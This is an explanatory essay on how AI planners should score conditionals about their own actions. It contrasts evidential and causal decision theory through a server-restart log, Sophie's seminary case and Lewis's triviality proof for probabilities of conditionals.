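# How an AI planner should evaluate conditionals about the actions it could take

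## What is a planner asking when it asks what would happen if it acted?

A planner is a system that compares possible actions, or sequences of actions, by their predicted results and picks one. A chess program is a planner, and so is a robot that simulates several grips on a cup before it moves its hand. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned simulators for robots, describes the basic arrangement, in which one mechanism proposes candidate behaviours, a model predicts the consequence of each, and a score ranks them. Another survey, *Agentic Robotics* (2026), lists this comparison of predicted results as one of the three main uses of such models in robots.

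The same design suits software. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) considers a coding agent whose database change is valid and matches the request but silently removes a constraint that other services depend on, so the damage arrives a step or two later. To catch such problems, Madapathi's planner simulates each candidate action for several steps, rejects any whose predicted course breaks a safety condition, and picks the most promising of the rest. If none remain, it defers.

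A planner compares actions using claims of the form "if I do A, C will follow". Such a claim is called a deliberative conditional when it is made by the one deciding whether to do A. A simulator's output for a candidate action is also a claim of this form, even if the planner never puts it into words, and it often has a probability attached. These claims have two readings, and planners that use different readings can choose opposite actions.

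### Actions, states and outcomes

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, divides a choice into actions, states and outcomes. Actions are what the chooser can do, states are facts outside the chooser's control that affect the outcome, and outcomes are the results the chooser cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are being dry but encumbered, dry and unencumbered, or wet.

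A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the chooser. The walker might assign 5 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, 10 to staying dry without one, and 0 to getting wet. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability if the chooser takes that action. At a 60% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

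Umbrellas have no influence on rain, so one probability of rain serves for both actions. Plenty of choices are less convenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that if he is going to pass the exam, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying changes his chance of passing. He needs one probability of passing for the case where he studies and another for the case where he does not. In general:

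expected utility of A = the sum, over all outcomes C, of P(C if A) × utility of C

Nobody much disputes the formula until someone asks what P(C if A) means.

The deliberative conditional links an action to its outcome, but it is easy to overlook because it is left implicit in a decision table. Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, illustrates this with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook finds five good eggs in a bowl and has to do something with a sixth, which may be rotten. In Savage's table, the entry for breaking a rotten egg into the bowl is "no omelette, five good eggs destroyed". That entry is a conditional about what would happen if the cook did this and the egg were rotten. If cooking worked differently, the entry would change, and the best action might change too. Shaffer, who has both machine and human planners in mind,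 concludes that a decision problem is incomplete until the chooser can assign a probability to each such conditional.

Some true conditionals about an action give no reason to take it. *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (Krzyżanowska, 2020) describes Charlie, who is short of money, and his wealthy friend Bob, who sees him at the Maserati dealership where Charlie's future son-in-law works. Bob concludes that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he can afford the five-star hotel where their friends want to spend a weekend. The inference is sensible, since people who buy Maseratis tend to have money. Charlie would love to be able to afford the hotel, but if he overheard Bob, he would not take the remark as advice on how to do so.

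### Evidence and effect

A conditional probability makes Bob's inference sensible. P(C given A) is the probability that A and C both hold, divided by the probability that A holds. If we count cases, it is the fraction of the cases where A holds in which C also holds. It measures how strongly one should expect C on learning A, regardless of why A and C go together. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

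*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 1994) has the standard illustration of a distinction that ordinary conditioning misses. Conditioning on a barometer's reading treats "I observed the barometer at this reading" and "I set the barometer to this reading" alike. But only the observation is evidence of a coming storm, since anyone can force a barometer to that reading on a fine day.

Telling these cases apart requires an account of what causes what, which is usually written as a causal graph. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects. In the barometer example, air pressure is a common cause of the reading and the storm, so an arrow runs from it to each, and no arrow connects the reading and the storm. If the data don't record air pressure, it is a hidden common cause, and the reading and the storm will be correlated with nothing in the data to explain why.

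The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal process alone. Randomised drug trials aim to do this by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, which income or health insurance might otherwise have determined. On the graph, an intervention deletes the arrows that point into the variable. Pearl writes the probability of C when something from outside sets A as P(C given do(A)).

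P(C if A), the score for the conditional "if I do A, C will follow", can be read in two ways. On the evidential reading, it is P(C given A), the probability of C after learning that A is done. On the interventional reading, it is P(C given do(A)), the probability of C when A is set by something other than its usual causes.

### A server that may need restarting

Suppose a company's operators look after a fleet of servers and keep a log of 1,000 cases. For each case, the log records whether the operators restarted the server and whether an outage followed. Inspectors later found that the server had a certain fault in 200 of the cases and was sound in the other 800.

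The operators could not see the fault, but they had an alarm and restarted a server whenever it sounded. It sounded for 180 of the 200 faulty servers and 80 of the 800 healthy ones. Nobody recorded the alarm in the log.

A restart helps a faulty server and makes no difference to a sound one. Faulty servers had outages in 40% of cases with a restart and 80% without one. Sound servers had outages in 5% of cases, whether or not they were restarted.

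| | Restarted | Outages after a restart | Left alone | Outages with no restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (200) | 180 | 72 | 20 | 16 |
| Sound (800) | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| All (1,000) | 260 | 76 | 740 | 52 |

Restarting does not raise the outage rate in either of the upper rows, and it halves the rate among the faulty servers. But someone with only the log has only the bottom row. There, outages followed 76 of 260 restarts (29.2%) and 52 of the 740 cases without a restart (7.0%), which makes restarting look harmful.

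The explanation is that the operators mostly restarted faulty servers. Of the 260 servers they restarted, 180 (69%) were faulty, while only 20 of the 740 they left alone (less than 3%) were faulty, so the bottom row compares a mostly faulty group with an almost entirely healthy one.

If the company restarted every server, whether or not there was an alarm, 40% of the 200 faulty servers and 5% of the 800 sound ones would have outages. That is 80 plus 40, or 120 outages in 1,000 cases (12%). If the company restarted none, 160 faulty servers and 40 sound ones would have outages, for a total of 200 (20%). Restarting every server would therefore lower the outage rate by 8 percentage points compared with restarting none.

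In the causal graph, arrows run from the fault to the alarm, from the alarm to the restart, and from both the fault and the restart to the outage. The fault is therefore a hidden common cause of the restart and the outage. A rule of restarting every server cuts the arrow from alarm to restart, so the only remaining link between restarts and outages is the restarts' own effect in preventing them. The calculation then weights faulty and sound servers by their shares of the whole fleet rather than their shares of the restarted group, which statisticians call adjustment.

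The 12% and 20% figures assume that a restart would have helped the 20 faulty servers that set off no alarm as much as the 180 that did. If restarts were less effective against silent faults, both figures would be wrong, and nobody could detect the error from the log.

Automated planners already face choices much like this one. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents in charge of live online services for 90 minutes at a time. The agents could read a growing history of alerts and restart, scale or roll back parts of the system. About sixty faults occurred per run. The agents often worked out which alerts belonged together and where a fault lay, but they almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100.

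### Two scores and two rules

To turn the server case into a decision, we can assign a utility of −100 to an outage and −5 to a restart. Restarting then has an expected utility of −5 minus 100 times the probability of an outage. Leaving the server alone has an expected utility of −100 times that probability.

| Reading | Outage if restarted | Outage if left alone | Score for restarting | Score for leaving alone |
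|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, from the log | 29.2% | 7.0% | −34.2 | −7.0 |
| Interventional | 12% | 20% | −17 | −20 |

Each reading goes with a decision rule. Under evidential decision theory, a planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility on the evidential reading. If it takes its probabilities from the log's frequencies, it leaves the server alone. Under causal decision theory, a planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility when only the action's effects count. The interventional reading is one way to make "only the effects" precise, and on that reading the planner restarts the server.

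The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who compared the two rules in 1978, called the causal quantity "utility" and the evidential one "value", meaning value as news. In the server example, a restart in the log is bad news about a server, but restarting is also the best thing to do when nobody knows the server's condition. The case for the causal rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory is that a good decision aims at the good and not just at signs of the good. Evidentialists reply that a planner that better understood what drives its own choice would not get such bad news from it.

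Restarting a server affects the outcome, but in the purest examples the action has no effect on what the chooser fears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models describes Cheryl, who unknowingly has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana, which she enjoys, and likely to get a migraine. She eats a banana on 90% of the days with the deficiency and 10% of the others, the same proportions in which the operators restarted faulty and sound servers. She gets migraines at the same two rates.

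If we learn that Cheryl has eaten a banana, we should put her chance of a migraine at about 65%, against 12% if we learn that she has not. If a migraine has a value of −20 and a banana a value of 1, the evidential scores are about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining. If we instead intervene to set whether she eats, the chance of a migraine is 26% either way, and the scores are −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining. So under the evidential rule, in its simplest form, Cheryl should not eat the banana, even though eating it is only a sign of a migraine and does not cause one.

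### The same gap in real records

*Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the server problem in Microsoft's cloud. When the central controller loses contact with a machine, it can reboot the machine or redeploy, which means moving the customers' virtual machines elsewhere. The records came from an older policy that chose between the two by rules of thumb based on diagnostic signals, which only partly revealed the machine's condition. Comparing average downtime after reboots with average downtime after redeployments would therefore have compared machines in different states of health.

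Choosing actions at random would have removed the difficulty, but Zhang and colleagues judged that too costly and disruptive for machines that customers were using. They instead tried to estimate downtime given do(action) from the old records. After deployment, average downtime was 53% lower than under the older policy. The do(action) reading may not account for the whole drop, because the older policy ignored the machine's workload and the new system also had safeguards that could override its estimates. Zhang and colleagues also had a record of the signals behind the old policy's choices, an advantage that the server example lacks.

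Medical researchers call this pattern confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide to studying drug effects in large populations, defines it as the case where the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of the disease, is associated with the outcome. Sicker patients are more likely to get the drug and more likely to do worse, so the drug appears to cause the worse outcomes. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated studies of a hypothetical treatment in critically ill patients to find out how readily such research would make a treatment look useless or harmful.

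The opposite error is also possible. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes a model that estimated the risk of death for patients in hospital with pneumonia, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. Patients with asthma were rated low-risk because hospitals had often given them effective intensive care. The estimate may have been an accurate forecast of how these patients fared under the usual treatment. But using it to send them home would probably have made them worse, because they would have lost the care that had kept their risk low.

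The two readings often agree. Madapathi holds that a planner's forward model (a learned model that predicts the next states from the present state and an action) has to answer the interventional question. Ordinary conditional probabilities are enough for this, according to Madapathi, if the planner conditions on its own action and the full state, and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome. The server log does not meet this condition because it does not record the fault.

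But the 29.2% in the log is the rate of outages after restarts by operators who had just heard an alarm. Suppose the company replaces them with a planner that has the log but no alarm, and that will restart a server only if its own calculation favours a restart. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of an outage given that this planner restarts this server, which may not be 29.2%.

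## Are conditionals about one's own options indicative or counterfactual?

An operator considering a restart can think "if I restart this server, it will stay up" or "if I were to restart this server, it would stay up". The first sentence is indicative and the second is subjunctive. Many philosophers class the second as a counterfactual, meaning a claim about what would happen under a supposition that may be false. An intuitive but questionable approach is to give indicatives the evidential reading and counterfactuals the interventional one.

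The philosopher David Lewis sorted people in much this way over a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A chooser can take an opaque box alone or with a clear box that holds a thousand dollars. The opaque box holds a million if a reliable predictor expected the chooser to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Fusco quotes Lewis's diagnosis in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*. People who take one box are convinced by indicatives, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". People who take both, Lewis among them, are convinced by counterfactuals. They reason that, whatever is in the opaque box, they would be a thousand dollars poorer if they left the clear one.

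### Where the two forms come apart

The contrast is clearest in sentences about the past. Almost everyone accepts "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because Kennedy was certainly killed. Far fewer accept "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which requires a second assassin to have been standing by. Khoo's *On indicative and subjunctive conditionals* gives the usual slogan, that the indicative is epistemic and the subjunctive metaphysical. The indicative concerns what to believe on learning that the if-clause is true, and the subjunctive concerns how the world would have gone if it had been true.

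Each form has a standard test. For an indicative, Frank Ramsey advised adding the if-clause hypothetically to one's beliefs and then seeing what to think of the main clause. For a counterfactual, Lewis and Robert Stalnaker considered the possible worlds where the if-clause holds and asked whether the main clause holds in the ones most similar to the actual world.

With sentences about the future, the two tests usually agree. "If it rains tomorrow, the picnic will be cancelled" and "if it were to rain tomorrow, the picnic would be cancelled" seem to be true or false together. Torre, in *Future-Directed Counterfactuals, Practical Reasoning, and the Open Future*, explains this by noting that our expectations about the future rest mostly on our beliefs about what causes what. To separate the tests, we need an action that would be evidence about something already in place.

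In *Indicative versus subjunctive in future conditionals*, Torre adapts such a case from Morton (2004). Sergeant James, a bomb-disposal expert, is looking at a patch of dirt that probably hides a landmine. He never steps anywhere unless he is certain it is safe, and his colleague Sanborn, watching from a distance, knows this. Sanborn can properly say "if James steps there, it won't explode", because if he learned that James had stepped there, he would conclude that James had found the ground safe. But "if James were to step there, it would explode" also seems true. James may accept both sentences himself, but only the "would" sentence explains why he keeps off the dirt.

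The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* raises the possibility that the conditionals in such pairs don't divide accurately into two kinds by meaning, and that "if" simply has different effects when combined with different tenses and auxiliary verbs.

### The case for "would"

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that it is rational for a person weighing a major decision to ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. They therefore build their theory on sentences of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen", and weight each outcome c by the probability of that sentence rather than by the conditional probability of c given a.

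In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco illustrates the advantage of evaluating options with counterfactuals. People who see a therapist are more likely than others to be anxious, so an appointment is evidence of anxiety. But this is no reason to stay away, because the visit does not cause the anxiety. The probability that one would be anxious if one were to go is therefore no higher than the probability that one is anxious anyway.

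Torre adds an argument from how people form such beliefs. Suppose you see a boulder rolling towards some picnicking hikers, and you shout to warn them. Your reason for shouting cannot include the plain belief that the boulder will hit them, since no plan that starts from that premise ends with the boulder missing. You need to know what would happen if you did nothing, if you shouted, or if you jumped in front of it. On Torre's account, you start from the present positions and forces, add each option in turn, and imagine what follows. A robot's planner does much the same with a learned simulator.

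You may also be certain that you will not jump in front of the boulder, partly because you would be crushed if you did. Torre, following Jonathan Bennett, observes that people still use counterfactuals when they are sure the if-clause is false, but have no use for indicatives in that case.

### DeRose's indicatives

In 2010 Keith DeRose argued that people deliberate with indicatives. Dohrn quotes and disputes the argument in *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation*. Part of DeRose's evidence is that it sounds odd to say "if I tempt Eve, she will sin, but if I were to tempt her, she wouldn't". If the two forms had clearly different meanings, a speaker should be able to accept both halves, as with the Oswald pair. DeRose concluded that the two forms mean nearly the same thing and that both belong with the indicatives.

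This view has to account for well-supported indicatives that are bad guides to action. In DeRose's example, Sophie is choosing between a seminary and the army. She knows that choosing the seminary would be very strong evidence that she has a certain genetic condition, which almost always kills before 40. So she has good grounds for "if I go to the seminary, I will die before 40". But her choice of career will not affect whether she has the condition.

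DeRose attributed the problem to backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposed action back to what must have led to it. Sophie supposes that she goes to the seminary, infers that she probably has the condition, and then reasons forward to an early death. DeRose called an indicative that depends on such grounds "deliberationally useless". On this account, the "were" form can signal that the if-clause is probably false. It also marks a conditional as fit for use in a decision, because a speaker may not assert it on backtracking grounds.

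A card game in Bonanno (2020), *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, shows how two honest advisers can disagree. It simplifies DeRose's version of an example by Gibbard. Pete and Gus each draw a card from a deck numbered 1, 2 and 3, and each sees only his own. Pete can quit and keep the $1,000 he has already won, or he can play. If he plays, he doubles his money if his card is higher than Gus's and loses it all if it is lower. Pete has the 1 and Gus has the 2.

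Zack, who has seen only Gus's card, knows that Pete holds either the 1 or the 3 and is not stupid enough to play if he holds the 1. He writes "if Pete plays he will win". Jack has seen both cards and writes "if Pete plays he will lose". Neither has made a mistake, but only Jack's note helps Pete. DeRose explains this by saying that Zack reasoned backwards, from Pete's playing to the high card that would have prompted it.

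### Objections to the ban on backtracking

Dohrn argues that Zack can derive the conditional without reasoning backwards, by starting from Pete's method of playing only when he knows that his card is the higher one. Dohrn instead holds that Zack's note is useless to Pete because it holds only while Pete sticks to the method. If Pete played because of the note, he would have abandoned the method, and the note would have lost its support. More generally, Dohrn claims that a conditional is useless in a deliberation if it is acceptable only so long as the deliberation does not depend on it.

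The 29.2% outage rate in the server log has this weakness, since a planner that acted on the figure would no longer be following the operators' alarm. Dohrn's rule is harder to apply to Sophie, because her conditional fails under it only if relying on the statistic would break the link between the condition and her choice, and the story leaves that open.

Dohrn also thinks that some backtracking is legitimate. Suppose I believe that I should go to an exhibition only if my motive is love for the art, and I realise that if I go, it will be out of snobbery. This thought backtracks from the act to its motive, and it seems a fair reason to stay at home. Dohrn also uses a more contested example from Andy Egan, in which pressing a button kills all psychopaths, but very probably only a psychopath would press it.

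The "were" form also causes trouble. In an example from Lewis, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he were to ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Dohrn finds it perfectly natural to say, on these grounds, "if Jim were to ask Jack for help later today, Jack would help him". DeRose allows such uses when the speaker makes the backtracking explicit, but Dohrn cannot see how to reconcile this with the claim that "were" exists to mark a conditional as free of backtracking.

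Dohrn's alternative keeps the most-similar-worlds test for "were" sentences but adds that when an indicative is assertable, the worlds that support it must count among the most similar. This explains why nobody can accept both halves of the Eve sentence, and why Zack should not say "if Pete were to play, he would win". The most similar worlds also include some where a small accident, such as an extra neuron firing, makes Pete play regardless of his reasons. In those worlds his playing has nothing to do with his card, so the accident is roughly equivalent to an intervention.

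Another critic, David Barnett, objected to the role of deliberation in DeRose's theory. If the meaning of a "were" sentence involves the concept of deliberation, then nobody without that concept could understand one, and Barnett thought this too demanding. DeRose (2012) rejected the charge and clarified that "were" sentences differ from plain ones in their literal content, in ways that matter to how they work in deliberation. This is a stronger claim than a rule about when it is proper to assert them, and it may make the case of Jim and Jack harder for DeRose to explain. If freedom from backtracking is part of what "were" means, the sentence about Jack's help should sound contradictory when its grounds are spelled out, but it doesn't.

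### Three ways to keep the indicative

Others have kept the indicative and looked for a better filter than DeRose's. Sophie's choice is a good test once we add numbers. Suppose that of 100 people in her position, 20 have the condition. All 20 die before 40, and none of the others do. Nineteen of the 20 go to the seminary, along with one of the 80 healthy people, and everyone else joins the army. Then 19 of the 20 who choose the seminary die early (95%), as does 1 of the 80 who choose the army (about 1%). Since neither career affects the condition, the interventional probability of early death is 20% for both.

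Krzyżanowska worked with Sylvia Wenmackers and Igor Douven to develop the view that an indicative conditional expresses an inference from the if-clause, plus background knowledge, to the main clause. The inference may be deductive, inductive (resting on statistics) or abductive (an inference to the best explanation). On this view, bad advice comes from an abductive step. Zack's note depends on the best explanation of Pete's playing, whereas Jack's follows deductively from the cards and the rules.

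Krzyżanowska argues that backtracking is neither sufficient nor necessary for a conditional to be useless. A speaker can arrive at "If Malcolm wants a well-paid job, he should study law" by imagining the job and working back to what would lead to it, yet the conditional is good advice. A referee pointed out that a speaker could also arrive at it from general knowledge of means and ends, without backtracking. Krzyżanowska replied that some speakers do backtrack here, which is enough for the argument. But DeRose had in mind working back from an action to its causes, which differs from working back from a goal to an action.

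In an example on the other side, Felix finds an outlandish purple suede jacket, and his friend Felicity says that if he wears it, he will be able to wear just about anything. This is useless as advice to a timid dresser. Krzyżanowska argues that it involves no backtracking, because a disposition to feel comfortable in such clothes does not cause the ability to wear the jacket. That is debatable, since Felix's new confidence is supposed to explain why he wears the jacket, and it is natural to take the explanation as causal.

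Sophie's conditional fails Krzyżanowska's test if she first infers that she has the condition, as the best explanation of choosing the seminary, and then infers from the condition that she will probably die young. But she could reach the same conclusion directly from the fact that 19 of the 20 people who chose the seminary died young. That inference is inductive, and the test does not obviously exclude it. This is a serious gap for a planner that learns from records, because such a planner can pick up the correlation without representing any explanation. The test also provides no probability to replace the 95%.

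*Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory* (Cantwell 2012) uses a model of branching time, in which each moment has one past and may have several possible futures. On this account, an indicative conditional is only about the futures that are still open. The theory selects one open future where A holds as the relevant one, and "If A, C" is true if C holds in that future. If A holds in no open future, the sentence has no truth value.

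Cantwell thinks Gibbard and Harper should have used indicative conditionals instead of subjunctive ones. Subjunctives can describe possibilities that are no longer open, so they invite backtracking, which is reasoning from a different choice to a different past. For example, someone who knows that Jane got a raise can sensibly say, "If we were going to fire Jane tomorrow, we wouldn't have raised her salary last week." Indicatives cover only futures that are still open, and those all share the actual past, so nobody can use an indicative to backtrack.

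Whether this protects Sophie depends on how she regards her choice. If both careers are live, her genes are the same in every live future. "If I go to the seminary, I will die before 40" is then true if she has the condition and false if she does not. The same holds for the army, so each conditional has a probability of 20%. Suppose instead that her choice is already settled, but she does not know what it will be. If she is bound for the army, the seminary conditional has no truth value. Cantwell calculates a conditional's probability only from the cases where it has a truth value. Here those are the 20 people bound for the seminary, so the probability is 95% again. A deterministic program that represents its own choice as settled by its code and inputs would be in the same position.

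**Bonanno adds an assumption about the chooser.** Bonanno uses the simplest conditional in logic, the material conditional, on which "if I do A, C will follow" means only "either I don't do A, or C will follow". Its well-known defect is that it is true whenever the if-clause is false. Among Sophie's 100 people, "if I go to the seminary, I will die before 40" is true in this sense of 99, including the 80 who never go. "If I go to the seminary, I will live past 40" is true of 81, including the same 80. A planner that ranked actions by the probability of such sentences would get nonsensical rankings.

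Bonanno avoids this by requiring that a chooser regard every available action as possible and assign no probability to its own present choice. A chooser who believes the conditional then believes that C follows in every possibility where it does A, and there is always at least one such possibility. In one of Bonanno's examples, a hotel guest in Italy sees a tap marked "c", assumes that it means cold, and so believes that if he turns on the other tap he will get hot water. He is wrong, because the "c" stands for *caldo* (hot), but his choice makes sense given what he believes.

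Only a separate independence assumption rules out Sophie's inference. It requires the chooser to give each claim about its circumstances the same probability whichever action it supposes it takes. If Sophie gives the condition a probability of 20% supposing that she goes to the seminary, she must also give it 20% supposing that she joins the army. Her chance of early death is then the same under both. The material conditional causes no problem here, but the independence assumption alone rules out the inference, and it would do so for a more complicated conditional too.

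### What a planner can take from the dispute

The grammatical form of a conditional does not determine whether it describes an action's effects or what the action is evidence for. "Would" goes with effects in the Sergeant James example, but not in the Jim and Jack example or for some choosers in Newcomb's problem. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, someone who is still undecided can reasonably use a "were" sentence evidentially, saying "if I were to two-box, I would only get" the thousand, because that outcome is so probable if he takes both boxes. Bonanno treats the choice of form mostly as a matter of timing. One says "if I take" before deciding, "if I were to take" after deciding on something else, and "if I had taken" once the action is over, and all three can express the same belief.

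Philosophers agree more about Sophie. Gibbard and Harper's rule, DeRose, Krzyżanowska and Bonanno all exclude the inference from her choice to her genes, and Cantwell excludes it as long as her choice is open. They disagree about how far the exclusion extends. In Egan's example, Dohrn wants the thought "if I press the button, I am probably a psychopath" to count against pressing. DeRose's rule would exclude that thought, and Bonanno excludes it on principle, arguing that a person who treats his own leanings as evidence can keep changing his mind endlessly. Cantwell's theory allows it only if the choice is already settled.

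A simulator's output has no grammatical mood, but the same issue arises in how the simulator handles a proposed action. Suppose a planner enters "restart" for a server whose condition it cannot see. The simulator is backtracking if it raises its estimate of the probability that the server is faulty because servers restarted in the past were usually faulty. A simulator that doesn't backtrack keeps its estimate unchanged and predicts only the effects of a restart.

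## Can a planner assign probabilities to these conditionals?

A simulator that does not backtrack must still assign probabilities to its predictions. If a planner is considering restarting a server, for example, the simulator needs a probability for "if I were to restart this server, it would have an outage", and that probability should not depend on what the restart would reveal about the server. Shaffer argues that nobody has a coherent way to assign such probabilities. He concludes that decision theory is a poor foundation for planning by people or machines.

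### An omelette under different laws

Savage's omelette table takes for granted that the cook knows what a rotten egg does to an omelette. Shaffer keeps the cook and the eggs but changes the laws of nature. In the altered kitchen, a rotten egg added to five good ones makes a good six-egg omelette, and six good eggs in one bowl ruin each other. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away, and thinks it equally likely to be good or rotten. These are the utilities Shaffer assigns:

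| | Ordinary: good egg | Ordinary: rotten egg | Expected utility | Altered: good egg | Altered: rotten egg | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Saucer | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Throw away | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In the ordinary kitchen, the cook may break the egg into the bowl, break it into the saucer, or throw it away, but in the altered kitchen using the saucer is a mistake. Shaffer gives the bowl a value of 3.5 in the altered kitchen and so recommends throwing the egg away. The correct value is 4 (½ × 2 + ½ × 6), so using the bowl and throwing the egg away tie. A cook who doesn't know which laws hold therefore doesn't know whether to use the saucer, and Savage's table can't represent that uncertainty.

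Savage's answer was to add states. If the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, there are four states instead of two, one for each combination of a good or rotten egg with a yes or no to the culinary question. Richard Jeffrey turned this into a general recipe, which Shaffer calls the Jeffrey–Savage conversion. Jeffrey's example is a smoker who is deciding whether to quit and wants to live to 65. "Lives to 65" and "dies before 65" make poor states, because smoking changes their probabilities. The conversion replaces them with four:

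- the smoker lives to 65 whether or not he quits;
- he lives to 65 only if he keeps smoking;
- he lives to 65 only if he quits;
- he dies before 65 either way.

Each act now has exactly one outcome in each state, and the states are supposed to have the same probabilities whichever act the smoker chooses. Jeffrey thought that the smoker could decide using only statistics on how long smokers and quitters live, and that the converted table would always give the same expected utilities as the original. If Jeffrey was right, the smoker would need no causal knowledge and could skip the conversion.

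But each of the four states is a pair of conditionals, and the pair still needs a probability. "He lives to 65 only if he quits" means that he would live that long if he quit and would not if he smoked. In the server example, the two converted states in which a restart would be followed by an outage have a combined probability of 12% if the conditionals describe effects, and 29.2% if the planner bases their probabilities on the frequencies in the log. Shaffer rejects Jeffrey's proposal because it uses the second kind of probability even where the two kinds differ.

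### Lewis's triviality proof

The most natural proposal is that the probability of "if A, C" is P(C given A). Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, introduced conditional propositions as the ones that have this probability. The proposal fits the way people judge simple cases. For example, they judge that "if the fair die landed on an even number, it landed on six" has a probability of one third, which is P(six given even).

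Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, proved that the proposal cannot hold in general. Write A > C for "if A, C", and suppose that P(A > C) = P(C given A) for every reasonable assignment of probabilities. Suppose also that C and not-C are both possible given A. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(A > C) = P(A > C given C) × P(C) + P(A > C given not-C) × P(not-C)

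Now consider someone who has just learned C. This person has a new assignment of probabilities, and the supposed equality must hold for it too. C is now certain, so it is certain given A, and A > C gets probability 1. By the same reasoning, someone who has just learned not-C gives A > C probability 0. Therefore

P(A > C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C)

Since P(A > C) was supposed to equal P(C given A), P(C given A) would have to equal P(C). This means no A could be evidence for or against any C. One third would have to equal one sixth in the die example, and 29.2% would have to equal 12.8%, the outage rate over all 1,000 cases, in the server log.

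Lewis's sequel, *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, states that no uniform interpretation of the conditional makes the equality hold, except in trivial cases. One reply is to give up uniformity. In *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, Bacon (2014) lets the proposition that a conditional expresses vary with the salient evidence. A person who has just learned C may then express a different proposition by "if A, C" than before, so the proof can no longer combine the two cases. Bacon gives models in which this version of the equality holds without collapse. In *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, Fitelson (2019) objects that Lewis's argument sets too high a standard for rational requirements on probabilities, one that Lewis himself later dropped in other contexts.

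Cantwell's theory offers another solution. It gives a conditional about an already settled choice the probability P(C given A), and Lewis's proof does not apply because the conditional can lack a truth value. Wolfgang Schwarz describes a problem for such theories that directly affects planners. Someone comparing two options may want to say "if I restart the server it will stay up, and if I don't it will fail". One if-clause must be false, so that half of the sentence has no truth value and the whole can never be true. Counting such a sentence as true when one half is true and the other has no value would make "two plus two is four, and if A, C" true whenever A is false, just like the material conditional.

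These repairs would at best make 29.2% the probability of a conditional about the server, and that figure does not tell a planner what effect a restart would have. Leitgeb (2012) proved a triviality result for counterfactuals also, and distinguished two degrees of belief in a counterfactual that cannot always be equal, one from supposing the if-clause and the other from the sentence's truth conditions.

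A planner may not need a proposition here, though. The expected-utility formula uses a weight for each outcome, and the planner can get that weight directly by supposing that it takes the action. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, distinguish two ways of supposing something, which match the two conditionals about Oswald and Kennedy. On their account, evidential and causal decision theory use the same formula and differ only in which kind of supposition provides the weights.

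For the causal kind, Elstein and Williams propose that the weight should match the planner's best estimate of the chance of C given A. Suppose a planner is 20% confident that a restarted server would have a 40% chance of an outage, and 80% confident that the chance would be 5%. The weight is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. This calculation does not treat the 12% as the probability that a sentence is true, so Lewis's proof does not apply to it. Elstein and Williams think conditional sentences are still useful, mainly for deliberating and for giving other people reasons.

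### Gibbard and Harper's two expected utilities

Gibbard and Harper did want a sentence, and they defined two kinds of expected utility to mark the difference it makes:

U(A) = the sum, over all outcomes C, of P(A > C) × utility of C

V(A) = the sum, over all outcomes C, of P(C given A) × utility of C

Here A > C is the counterfactual "if I were to do A, C would happen", so U is the causal score and V the evidential one. Gibbard and Harper also worked out when the two agree. Shaffer sets out their two axioms:

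1. If A and A > C are both true, then C is true.
2. A > not-C is true exactly when A > C is false.

Suppose the planner does A. If A > C is true, C follows by the first axiom. If A > C is false, A > not-C is true by the second axiom, and not-C follows by the first. So when the planner does A, A > C is true exactly when C is true, and therefore P(A > C given A) = P(C given A).

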